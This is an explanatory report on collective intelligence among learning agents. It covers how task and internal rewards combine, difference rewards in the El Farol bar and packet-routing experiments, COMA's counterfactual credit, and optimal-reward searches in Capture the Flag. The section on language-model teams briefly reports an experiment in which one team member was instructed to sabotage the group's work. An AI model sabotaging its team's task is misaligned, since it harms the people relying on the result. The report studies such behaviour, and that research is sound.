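# Collective intelligence among artificial agents, and how external and internal rewards combine in groups of learners

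## Groups of learning agents, their rewards, and the meanings of collective intelligence

Collective intelligence among artificial agents is the capacity of a group of programs to solve problems or reach goals together. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and usually learns from the results. Groups of agents route data through networks, play team games, explore simulated spaces and, in recent systems built on language models, hold discussions and divide up work. What each agent learns depends on its reward, a number that rates what just happened. Part of the reward may come from the task, such as a point for a goal, and part from a signal outside the task, such as a bonus for visiting somewhere new. These parts are hard to balance in a group, because a reward that teaches each member well can still lead the whole group to a bad result. Researchers also disagree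 about what counts as an intelligent group.

### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with many

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. At each step the agent observes all or part of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

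The standard theory for one agent assumes an environment with fixed rules, where the same action in the same state always has the same chance of each outcome. A second learner breaks this assumption. Suppose two delivery robots share a building with two corridors. Robot B happens to use the right corridor, so robot A learns that the left one is quick. Then B tries the left corridor, which makes A's estimate outdated, and A's correction makes what B had learned about A outdated too. Each robot's environment changes while it learns, so the proofs that a single learner will settle on a good policy no longer apply.

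A shared score also makes it hard to work out how much each agent contributed, which is the problem of credit assignment. If ten agents all receive the team's score and it rises by one point, nine of them may have done nothing useful, yet the algorithm strengthens whatever each of the ten was doing. The problem tends to get worse as the group grows, because one agent's effect on the score becomes harder to separate from everyone else's. A designer can avoid this by rewarding each agent only for its own results, but that can create a social dilemma, which Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, describe as a situation where every actor has an incentive to behave selfishly although all would be better off if all cooperated.

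Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, argue for using many learners instead of one to control a large system because the space of possible policies is too big for a single learner to search. For example, if ten agents have five actions each, a single learner controlling them all must choose among 5^10 joint actions, nearly ten million, at every step, while an agent that learns separately chooses among only five.

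### How external and internal rewards add up

In this report, the group objective is the function that measures how well the whole group does. Wolpert and Tumer call it world utility, and their central design problem is how to derive each agent's reward from it. External reward is the score that the task or its designer assigns to results. Internal reward is any other learning signal, such as novelty or dislike of inequality. Private reward is what a single agent actually learns from, whatever its mix of external and internal reward. Many papers use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" for external and internal.

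The commonest way to mix the two is to add them:

r_i = r_i(external) + β · r_i(internal)

Here r_i is the private reward of agent i, and β is the weight of the internal part. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for several agents at once, with α in place of β. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives both parts a weight and uses β for the external one, so comparing values across papers requires checking what each letter means. Only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking of policies.

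Giving internal reward too much weight can lead a robot to neglect its task. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel, which earns an external reward of 1 and an internal reward of 0.2, or enter an unfamiliar room, which earns an external reward of 0 and an internal reward of 0.7. The total reward is the external reward plus β times the internal reward. At β = 0.5, the total is 1.1 for the parcel and 0.35 for the room, so the robot delivers the parcel. At β = 2, both totals are 1.4. At β = 4, the total is 1.8 for the parcel and 2.8 for the room, so the robot explores instead of delivering. The robot switches when β exceeds 2, which is the external reward given up (1) divided by the internal reward gained (0.5). The learning algorithm is still working correctly after the switch, because it has found the best policy for the reward that the designer wrote.

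With two agents, a β that is too small can also do harm. Let the group objective be the sum of both agents' external rewards, and let each agent's internal reward be the other's external reward. Suppose an action earns an agent 1 but reduces its partner's reward by 3, so the group loses 2. The agent's private reward for the action is 1 − 3β, so it will take the action unless β is above 1/3. Suppose another action earns the agent 3 and reduces its partner's reward by 1. The group gains 2, but the agent's private reward is 3 − β, so it will refuse if β is above 3. Any β between 1/3 and 3 gives the right choice in both cases, and at β = 1 the private reward equals the group objective. In a large group, however, giving every agent the full total as its reward brings back the credit-assignment problem, so making every agent care about all the others is not a complete solution.

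### Internal rewards for exploring, for dealing with others, and learned ones

Designers add exploration rewards mostly where external reward is rare, since an agent that has never received any has nothing to learn from. In the version that Xiang and colleagues tested, each agent trains a model to predict its next observation from its current observation and action, and the model's error is the internal reward. A source of random events stays unpredictable, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for observing it. An older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, recounted by Barto, Singh and Lewis in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, instead rewards the agent for improvement in its predictions. Pure noise then produces no reward, because predictions of it never improve. Both are knowledge-based rewards in the classification used by the survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems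 and Swarms*, which separates them from competence-based rewards, which depend on what the agent can do, such as its progress at reaching some state.

Other internal rewards depend on the agent's relations with the rest of the group. For an influence reward, the agent estimates how likely a neighbour is to take each possible action given what the agent just did, and compares this with the same estimate when the agent's action is left out. The reward grows with the difference between the two distributions. It does not depend on whether the influence helps or harms the neighbour, so an agent can earn it by blocking a doorway as well as by opening one. Social value orientation describes how reward is divided between the agent and the others. It is an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° all the reward goes to the agent, at 45° the agent's reward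 equals the others' average, and at 90° all the reward goes to the others. The designer gives each agent a target angle, and the internal reward is a penalty that grows with the distance from that target.

Designers choose what curiosity and social value orientation mean, but in some systems an outer loop chooses the internal reward. Agents learn from a private reward in an inner loop, while the outer loop alters that reward and keeps the changes that improve an external score. Barto and colleagues tested this with one agent on a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes of food. The agent could eat only by opening a closed box and eating in the next step, before the food escaped. The external score was the amount it ate over its lifetime. The outer loop searched 54,000 candidate reward functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes, for the one that led to the highest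 score. The agent learned only from the candidate reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports that such searches can produce rewards resembling both familiar types, some tied to eating and some to activities that provide no food. If the reward function is a table of numbers, one can read off what it rewards, but this is much harder if it is a neural network.

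### Where the line between external and internal falls

Barto and colleagues argue that external and internal rewards can't be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside the agent. In animals every reward signal arises inside the body, and most depend on conditions both inside and outside it. The reward of food depends on hunger as well as on the food, and the reward of curiosity depends on outside events as well as on the ability to predict them. Reinforcement learning algorithms also work the same way whatever process generates the reward. Singh and colleagues redraw the usual diagram so that the learner's "environment" includes an internal part, comparable to an animal's own organs, and place all reward signals there. They conclude that no sharp computational feature separates the two kinds of reward, and that they differ by degree in how directly the rewarded behaviour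 serves evolutionary success. Aubret and colleagues keep a distinction but base it on the purpose of the behaviour rather than the source of the reward. They treat hunger as internal in its source but still extrinsic, because the purpose of acting on it is to get food.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more recent criterion, which counts a reward as intrinsic if the agent could compute it using only what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Curiosity meets this criterion, and so does influence when the agent computes it from its own observations, as in the experiments of Xiang and colleagues. Social value orientation meets it only if agents can see one another's rewards, which they often can't. Xiang and colleagues accordingly group it with centralised methods, although they call the added term an intrinsic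 motivation.

Who wrote a reward doesn't settle whether it is external or internal either, since the person who writes the task's score usually writes the curiosity bonus too. Wolpert and Tumer note that the designer of artificial agents can choose their entire "psychology", whereas a regulator has to work with the preferences people already have. The distinction therefore rests on the reward's role: it is external if the designer uses it to judge performance on the task, and internal if it is there to shape learning. A reward for fairness, for example, is internal when the task is to deliver parcels, but external when the task is to share them out fairly. Calling a reward "internal" in this sense doesn't imply that the agent has feelings or came up with its own goals.

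### What the terms mean for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in steps, often using tools and sending messages to other agents. Developers may train the model by reinforcement learning, with scores from human raters or automatic checks as rewards, and everything above applies during that phase. Once the model is in use, however, it normally receives no rewards and its weights stay fixed. Notes and earlier messages can still change what the agent does next by changing the text it reads.

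At that stage, the model's behaviour depends on the instructions in the prompt and the dispositions left by training. A prompt that offers ten points for reaching agreement contains an instruction about points, not a reward in the technical sense. The model may well behave as if the points mattered, but only because training has made it responsive to such text. Lieberman (2020), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems*, distinguishes goals that an outside entity gives to a system from the system's own goals. Instructions correspond at best loosely to the first kind, and dispositions to the second. For example, a disposition towards politeness may result from an external score that raters gave months earlier.

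In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) recount experiments in which adding one instruction, to think about what the other agents might do, changed how a group coordinated without any training. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found that instructions also have limits. They had teams of four models discuss for four rounds, took a majority vote as each team's answer, and in one condition told the team which member had the most expertise. Even with prompts tuned to encourage deference, the teams tended to settle between the expert's view and everyone else's. On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%.

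Pappu and colleagues suggest that this habit of compromise may be a by-product of training models to be agreeable. This is a conjecture, because their experiments varied what the teams knew and how large they were, but did not compare models with and without such training. The habit also helped the teams, which lost very little when one member was told to sabotage the work. The newest models in the teams, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, and later ones may defer more readily.

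### Four meanings of collective intelligence

Wolpert and Tumer use "collective intelligence" to mean a large set of interacting programs with little or no central control and a group objective that rates what they do. Their definition allows broadcasting the same signal to every program, but not a controller that steers each one individually. In this sense, a group does well just by reaching high values of its objective.

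Psychologists more often use "collective intelligence" to mean a general group factor, a single statistical factor that predicts how well a group performs across different tasks, much as general intelligence does for individuals. The concept comes from research on people. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that Anita Woolley and colleagues found that such a factor accounted for about 43–44% of the variation in performance among 192 groups, though later attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results.

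Riedl and Rosas argue for using "synergy" to mean information that several agents' behaviour carries jointly but no single agent's behaviour carries alone. For example, suppose two agents each hold a random bit and the question is whether the bits match. Knowing one bit leaves the chance of a match at 50%, while knowing both gives the answer. Riedl and Rosas object that the word is also used for any gain over independent agents, which makes claims of synergy hard to compare.

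A group has strong synergy if it scores at least as well as its best member would have alone. Pappu and colleagues count a tie as strong synergy, but Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, require the team to beat its best member. Weak synergy means only that the group beats the average of its members.

A group can meet one of these definitions and fail another. For example, four agents might score 50, 55, 60 and 80 alone, and 70 as a team. The team beats its members' average of 61.25 and satisfies a designer who needed 65, but the strongest agent would have done better alone. If the other three always copy the strongest agent, the team scores 80 and achieves strong synergy, at least where a tie counts, but their answers carry no joint information because they are all duplicates. The comparison with a best member also makes no sense for some objectives,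 such as running a network, which no single router could do alone.

Joint information does not guarantee success either. Agents can respond to one another in complex ways while the group moves away from its target. In the experiments that Riedl and Rosas describe, neither synergy nor its opposite, redundancy, predicted success on its own. Performance improved when the agents took different roles and also worked toward the same goal.

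A general factor describes performance across many groups and many tasks, so neither one team's success at one task nor a busy exchange of messages can establish it. *Superminds Test* (2026) argues that measuring collective intelligence in societies of agents requires structured tasks, and that surface activity is a poor guide. Such a factor could rank a hundred teams reliably even if every team performed worse than its own best member. The size of the members is also an unreliable guide to group ability. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compared eight language models as team members on 25 tasks from the CREW-Wildfire benchmark. The choice of model made a significant difference, but the middle-sized models did better than the large ones.

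## The bar problem: deriving each agent's reward from the group's objective

Wolpert and Tumer started from the group objective, which they write as G, and asked which private rewards would lead agents that pursue only those rewards to increase G. They call a system designed this way a COIN, short for "collective intelligence". Most fields that study large groups work in the other direction, starting from the members' goals and working out how the group will behave.

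The designer computes each agent's reward from the external score alone, and the tested rewards differ only in how they divide the credit for that score. None includes curiosity, fairness or any other internal signal. The framework assumes that each agent's learning algorithm is fairly good at increasing whatever reward it receives.

### Intelligence, factoredness and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer define an agent's "intelligence" narrowly, as the share of its possible actions that would have done no better for a given reward, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert describe it as a percentile in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*. If 60% of an agent's possible actions would have done no better, its intelligence is 0.6. The measure depends only on behaviour, so a lucky agent can score as well as a skilled one. When every agent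 has an intelligence of 1 for its own reward, none can gain by changing its action alone, so the group is at a Nash equilibrium.

Private rewards are factored if they rank each agent's actions in the same order as G. That is, when two situations differ only in what one agent does, that agent's private reward is higher in one of them if and only if G is higher there too. At a Nash equilibrium of a factored system, no single agent can raise G by changing its action.

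A weaker condition, that G rises whenever every agent's reward rises, is not sufficient. Road traffic meets it if G is the sum of the drivers' own rewards for arriving quickly. Yet drivers who each choose their own quickest route still produce traffic jams, because nothing in their rewards leads them towards the changes that would help everyone at once. Factoredness avoids this problem because it applies to one agent's change at a time, which is how independent learners change. However, it allows one agent to greatly reduce another's private reward as long as G goes up.

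Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own actions compared with everyone else's. It is the average size of the change in the agent's reward when only its own action changes, divided by the average size of the change when only the other agents' actions change. Wolpert and Tumer use it as a stand-in for intelligence because predicting how well a particular algorithm will learn from a particular reward is very hard.

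The simplest factored design gives every agent G itself as its reward, so an agent's reward rises only when G does. But the credit-assignment problem remains. In a large group, the other agents' actions affect G much more than any one agent's own actions do, so learnability is low.

Making rewards as learnable as possible can stop them from being factored. Suppose two agents each choose a positive or negative number, and G is the product of the two. A perfectly learnable reward for the first agent would depend only on its own number. But raising that number increases G when the partner's number is positive and decreases it when the partner's is negative, so no such reward can match G in both cases. Designers therefore usually look for the most learnable reward among those that are factored.

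### Why the difference reward is factored

Wolpert and Tumer's main proposal is the difference reward:

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z without agent i)

Here z stands for what all the agents do, and D_i is the reward of agent i. They call it the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film, because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. For a single round of simultaneous choices, the proof that it is factored takes four steps:

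1. Hold everyone else's actions fixed, and let agent i switch from action a to action b.
2. Its reward before the switch is G(a, others) − G(none, others). Afterwards it is G(b, others) − G(none, others).
3. The subtracted term is the same both times, since nothing agent i does appears in it.
4. The change in the reward is therefore G(b, others) − G(a, others), which is exactly the change in G.

The subtraction leaves the agent's incentives the same as under the shared reward. It removes much of the variation that comes from the other agents, which usually makes the reward easier to learn from.

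The proof holds for any fixed stand-in for the missing agent, including doing nothing, a default action, or a fractional mixture of actions that no real agent could take. But the choice affects learnability, and Tumer and colleagues report that a stand-in close to the agent's average action usually works better than doing nothing.

The argument considers changes by only one agent at a time, so it can't rule out bad equilibria that agents can escape only by changing together. Suppose two robots can each carry a small parcel, worth 1 to the group, or lift a large parcel together, worth 5. A robot that tries the large parcel alone achieves nothing. If both are carrying small parcels, G is 2. If one switched alone, G would drop to 1 and that robot's difference reward would fall too. Neither robot therefore has an incentive to switch, although G would be 5 if they switched together.

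The argument also assumes that the other agents' actions stay fixed. In a system that runs over time, an agent's action may change what its neighbours do later. The subtracted term then depends on the agent, unless the designer also removes everything the agent influences, which Wolpert and Tumer call its effect set. Designers often have to guess what this set contains.

### 168 agents and seven nights

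Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on a version of economist W. Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. In their version, each of 168 agents picks one night a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x · exp(−x/6) to the group, and G is the sum over all seven nights. A night's value is zero with no visitors, peaks at six, and falls to almost nothing when the bar is packed. Having six visitors every night would take only 42 agents, a quarter of the group, but all 168 must pick a night.

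Spreading the agents evenly puts 24 on each night and gives a total of about 3.1. Putting six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh gives about 13.2, because six nights are at their peak and only the seventh is worth practically nothing.

Wolpert and Tumer compared three private rewards. Equal division splits each night's value equally among the agents who came. The shared reward gives every agent the total value for the week. The difference reward gives an agent the value of its night minus what that night would have been worth without that agent. The numbers below are calculated from the formula for a night's value.

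| Visitors on the night, including the agent | Reward under equal division | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.368 | +0.034 |
| 7 | 0.311 | −0.027 |
| 12 | 0.135 | −0.135 |
| 24 | 0.018 | −0.058 |
| 25 | 0.016 | −0.052 |
| 132 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Under equal division, an agent on the night with 132 visitors earns almost nothing, but it would earn 0.311 as the seventh visitor on a six-person night. Agents therefore leave the crowded night for the others until every night has 24. No agent then gains by moving, because a 25th visitor would earn 0.016 instead of 0.018. Every agent now has an intelligence of 1 for its own reward, but the group gets less than a quarter of what it could have.

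Under the difference reward, the same agent would receive −0.027 for joining the six-person night, because its arrival lowers the total by that amount. It does slightly better by staying in the crowd. The even spread is not stable either. An agent on a night with 24 visitors receives −0.058, but it would receive −0.052 if it switched to another night and brought attendance there to 25. One more visitor makes little difference on a crowded night, so agents do better on nights that are already fuller, and attendance grows on one night while it falls towards six on the others.

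The agents used a very simple learning rule. Each kept an estimate of the reward for each of the seven nights. After each week, it moved its estimate for the night it had attended part of the way towards the reward it had received. It then chose its next night at random, favouring nights with higher estimates, and the randomness decreased over time. Wolpert and Tumer used the same settings for all three rewards and averaged the results over 50 runs.

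With equal division, the group scored badly and got worse as the agents learned. The shared reward and the difference reward both led to the best possible total, but the shared reward was much slower. When only one night of the week had any value, it took 1,250 weeks, about 5 times as long as the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. The difference reward therefore took roughly 200 to 250 weeks in both versions. In the version with one valued night, Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents and measured the results after 2,000 weeks. The shared reward worked well in small groups and worse in larger ones, while the difference reward was much less sensitive to group size.

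Learnability explains the gap in speed. Wolpert and Tumer derive a formula for how many times more learnable the difference reward is than the shared reward when agents are spread evenly across the nights. They report about 11, but the formula gives about 23 for 168 agents and a peak at six visitors. A factor of about 2.6 comes from an agent's difference reward depending on one night instead of seven. The remaining factor of about 8.6 comes from the subtraction, which cancels most of the effect of the other visitors on that night. The difference reward also needs less communication, since an agent only has to know the attendance on its own night.

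The simulated system was not quite factored, because the difference reward ignored how an agent's visit this week affects what other agents learn and therefore where they go later. This omission did no visible harm in the bar problem, where agents affect one another only through their rewards.

An internal reward could also undo the design in the bar problem. Suppose the designer adds a novelty bonus of 0.1, multiplied by a weight β, for choosing a night that the agent hasn't visited recently. An agent that leaves the crowd of 132 for a six-person night lowers the total by about 0.027, so the move raises its combined reward once β is above about 0.27. A smaller bonus could still help the agents try all seven nights early on without disrupting the settled arrangement. In general, adding an internal reward to a difference reward is safe if the bonus never outweighs a loss to G. That is hard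 to guarantee when each agent has only a small effect on G.

### Routing packets through a network

The bar is a toy problem with a known best answer, but the same conflict between individual and group occurs in computer networks. A conventional router sends each packet along the path that looks quickest for that packet and ignores the delay this causes to other traffic. Suppose the total delay at a router is the cube of its load. At a load of 2 the total is 8, and at a load of 3 it is 27. The third unit is delayed by 9, its share of the 27, but adds 19 to the total.

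Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, tested an alternative on two small simulated networks, each with a bottleneck. They treated each router-destination pair as an agent. All agents with the same destination shared one reward, based on the total delay minus what the total would have been without their traffic. Each packet carried a running sum of these differences in its header, and the destination sent the sum back to the routers that had handled the packet, so no central controller was needed.

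They compared three methods under light, medium and heavy traffic, with 50 runs of each. A shortest-path method with full knowledge of the loads on the network averaged delays 12.5% above the optimum. A COIN with the same knowledge reached the optimum. A COIN that had to learn from local observations closed 36% of the gap between the shortest-path method and the optimum. From the delays they report, it averaged about 8% above the optimum. The share of the gap it closed ranged from about 46%, on the smaller network under heavy traffic, to about 20% on the larger one.

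Wolpert and colleagues stress that the learning COIN won despite its limited knowledge, but its routers had help from the full-knowledge shortest-path method. As a precaution, each router chose at random between its own preferred path and the one that method recommended. The result therefore supports the difference reward as a way to improve on existing routing, but it is weaker evidence of how well the routers could have learned without that help.

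A follow-up study, *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, looked at networks in which adding capacity makes traffic slower. This can happen under shortest-path routing because every router sends its traffic over the new link and together they overload it. The COIN avoided the paradox, even though its reward still relied on the approximation that current traffic does not affect the averaged loads routers see later. Ideal shortest-path routing produced costs up to 32% higher than the COIN did.

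### A wrong guess about whom an agent affects

Leaving out indirect effects did little harm in the bar and network problems, but Wolpert and Tumer also built a problem in which leaving them out ruins the result. They divided the agents into leaders and followers, with two followers per leader. Each follower had to attend the same night as its leader, regardless of the night the follower picked. G was a sum over the leaders, and each term depended on the three nights that a leader and its two followers attended.

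In a simplified case with two nights, numbered 0 and 1, a trio adds 1 to G if it attends night 1 and nothing if it attends night 0, so every leader should pick night 1. Suppose the formula for G also assigns a value of 2 to a leader on night 0 whose followers are on night 1. That combination never occurs, because followers always go where their leader goes.

The designer can "remove" an agent by setting its night to 0. If the designer does this to all three members of the trio, a leader who picks night 1 receives 1 − 0 = 1 and one who picks night 0 receives 0, so the leader learns to pick night 1. But if the designer believes that the leader affects nobody else and sets only the leader's night to 0, a leader who picks night 1 is compared with the impossible case worth 2 and receives 1 − 2 = −1, while one who picks night 0 still receives 0. The leader then learns to pick night 0, and the group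 does worse as the leader gets better at learning. Step 3 of the proof fails because the subtracted term now depends on the leader's action, through its followers.

Wolpert and Tumer ran this test with values chosen to make such mistakes harm performance as much as possible, and assigned each agent's effect set at random. Performance started low and declined. After 500 weeks they switched on a second, slower procedure called macrolearning. It used past attendance to find the two agents whose choices correlated most closely with each agent's own, and put them into that agent's effect set. The group's performance jumped to the optimum. When the values were drawn at random, they applied macrolearning at week 2,000. Performance dipped briefly and then rose to the optimum, while groups without macrolearning stayed at the same level.

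So designers don't have to know in advance which agents affect which others, if they can find out while the system runs. The experiment made this unusually easy, because the followers copied their leaders perfectly and the procedure was set to look for exactly two agents. Correlation also can't distinguish a leader from a follower, or influence from a shared cause. If two routers both react to the same congestion, their behaviour will correlate even though neither affects the other.

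### Scores for things that didn't happen, and agents with goals of their own

To compute a difference reward, the designer needs the value of G for a situation that didn't occur. In the bar problem, this takes one subtraction. More generally, a designer who has a formula for G can delete the agent's effect set from the record of events and apply the formula again. The designer doesn't have to simulate what the other agents would have done instead, which Wolpert and Tumer regard as a crucial strength. But as the leader-follower test shows, the formula may return misleading values for impossible situations.

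Often there is no such formula. Whether a team wins a match depends on everything that happens in it, so the designer can't calculate the result without one player by deleting that player from the record. The designer has to rerun the simulation for each agent from the same moment, which many systems don't allow. Even when a rerun is possible, the remaining agents may behave strangely in a situation they never trained for. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives this as one reason a shared reward worked better than counterfactual ones in its team of report-writing agents.

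The method also requires the designer to control everything that motivates the agents. Tumer and colleagues compare the difference reward to tolls that charge road users for the costs they impose on others. But an authority that sets tolls may have to ask drivers what they want and guard against lies, a problem studied in mechanism design, a branch of economics. COIN designers avoid this problem because they write the entire reward. They lose this advantage if the agents belong to competing firms, or if earlier training has left them with dispositions that the new reward doesn't replace.

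### Learning the comparison instead of computing it

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) replaced the extra simulations with a prediction. Its method, COMA, trains a neural network called a critic to predict the team's future reward from the full state of the game and the actions of all the agents. For each agent, the critic keeps the teammates' actions fixed and predicts the team's future reward for every action the agent could have taken. The agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction across all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each one.

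Suppose an agent has three actions with predicted results of 10, 6 and 2, and chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The weighted average is 7, so the credits are +3, −1 and −5. Training makes the first action more likely and the others less likely. The agents need the critic only during training, and afterwards each acts on its own observations.

Wolpert and Tumer's group had already considered subtracting an average of this kind, under the name "aristocrat utility", but saw a problem in that the average depends on the agent's own policy. As the agent learns, its policy changes, which changes its reward and therefore what it should learn. Foerster and colleagues avoid this circularity because they adjust action probabilities directly. For that kind of learning, subtracting the average reduces the noise in the adjustment without changing its expected direction.

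COMA was tested on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit and seeing only as far as its weapons could reach. All agents received the same reward, based on damage, kills and victory. In four scenarios COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of its battles on average. A version with a central critic but without individual credit won 83%, 67%, 65% and 36%. The gain is small in the first scenario, where the margins of error overlap, and clearer in the other three. In the fourth and hardest scenario, a simple hand-written rule that had the units advance and concentrate their fire won 63%, more than either version.

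### Difference rewards for drones and fire crews

Researchers still use the exact difference reward where they can compute it. In *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025) simulated teams of two or four drones that searched a 50-by-50-metre area for two intruders. The group objective was the number of intruders that at least one drone could detect at each step. A drone's difference reward was therefore the number of intruders that it alone detected. Over 20 runs, drones trained on this reward learned faster and achieved better final results than drones trained on the shared reward, and the advantage was larger with four drones than with two, as the learnability argument predicts. But when two drones follow the same intruder, both receive zero for it, as if they had found nothing, even though the team would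 lose the intruder if both left.

Tasks that need several agents at once cause a similar problem, because removing one agent from a group that is still too small often leaves the team's score unchanged. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes an earlier remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the score would change. A robot waiting alone at a job that needs three can then receive credit for being there.

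Moghaddasi's own experiment compares the exact calculation with a learned estimate. He built a simulated forest fire on a 64-by-64 grid, where eight agents act as hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The simulator can return to any moment and repeat it with the same random events. For each agent, he replayed a single step without that agent's firefighting and used the extra burning as that agent's reward. When the two versions had different random events, the variance of the reward was 934 times larger.

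He trained eight teams with each type of reward, using the same learning algorithm, and tested them on thirty new fires. The score measured how much of the map burned and for how long, so lower was better. It was 26.6% with the shared reward and 20.9% with the difference reward. A simpler reward for fighting fire close to the flames gave 24.7%. A critic modelled on COMA's gave 27.0%, no improvement on the shared reward. Half of the teams trained with that critic had stopped learning because their action scores had reached a limit built into the software. Removing the limit did not help: the retrained teams scored 27.3%.

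Moghaddasi then examined four of the critics. Their predictions explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's results, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit he measured by replaying the fire to its end. They also ranked the twenty possible actions in nearly the same order for a bulldozer as for an aircraft. A critic learns only from the outcomes of actions that agents took, and has to infer what the alternatives would have done. Most of the variation in the team's result comes from the fire itself, so a critic can predict that result accurately and still be badly wrong about one agent's contribution.

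These findings concern one simulator and one family of critics, so they don't overturn COMA's results in StarCraft, where replaying a battle exactly was impossible. But they do show that a critic's accuracy about the team is poor evidence that it assigns credit correctly. The exact reward in the fire experiment covered only one step at a time, so a crew that cleared a firebreak received no direct credit for the burning that the firebreak later prevented.

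## Capture the Flag: internal rewards selected by wins and losses

When nobody has a formula for the group objective, a designer can still use an outer loop to search for private rewards that lead to good results. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this search a general form, the optimal reward problem. A learner spends a lifetime with a candidate reward r in one of a range of environments, and an external score F rates h, the full history of that lifetime. The optimal reward is:

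r* = the r with the highest average F(h) across environments and lifetimes

One candidate internal reward is the score itself, given to the learner step by step as it scores. The best candidate therefore can't do worse than the score, and it may do much better for a learner with limited time or abilities.

### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent spent 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its external score rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function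 that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because an agent with too strong an incentive to drink didn't eat often enough.

Given enough time, the agent could have learned the value of water from the food reward alone, since drinking makes eating possible. With the thirst penalty, it didn't have to relearn this in every environment. It still had to learn where the food and water were, because their positions were different in each one.

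More time doesn't help with every limitation. In a later experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward added a bonus for actions that the bird hadn't taken recently from the same place, and the bird then ate about 409.

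That reward weighted the bonus nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The parcel robot described earlier neglected its deliveries at a much lower weight on novelty, but that example assumed a learner that finds the best policy for any reward it receives. The bird's planner can't do that, so it does well with a reward that would mislead a perfect learner. The right balance between external and internal reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task.

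These internal rewards differ from shaping rewards in the strict sense, which are extra rewards designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Strict shaping rewards can speed up learning, but Singh and colleagues point out that their influence disappears as learning continues. They are also of limited use to a learner that can never reach the best policy. Many researchers use "reward shaping" more loosely for any extra reward set by hand, even one that might change the best policy.

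In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (2014), Liu, Singh and colleagues extended the problem to teams that share one score. They looked for a separate reward function for each agent that would lead to better team results than the shared score.

### Learning from the result of a match

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a team video game. The preprint, which led to a 2019 *Science* article, describes agents that DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Each team of two tries to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it back to its own. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is at its base. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are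 carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

Each agent received only a first-person view of 84 by 84 pixels and its game points. It chose an action 15 times a second, or 4,500 times per match. Teammates had separate policies and could not communicate outside the game.

Agents whose only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss learned nothing. Discounting was part of the difficulty. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a result 30 seconds away counts for only about 1% of its full value, and at the start of a match it counts for practically nothing. The agents also had to work out which of thousands of actions had contributed to the result.

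Jaderberg and colleagues therefore based the private reward on 13 game events. Five were things the agent did, namely capturing, picking up or returning a flag, and tagging an opponent with or without the flag. Two were being tagged with or without the flag. The other six were captures, pick-ups and returns by the teammate or by the opponents. Each agent had its own table of 13 weights, w, and received the corresponding number whenever an event occurred. The two loops can be written as:

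Inner loop: π_w = the policy that maximises the expected sum of γ^t · w(event at step t)

Outer loop: w* = the weights that maximise the probability that a team using π_w wins

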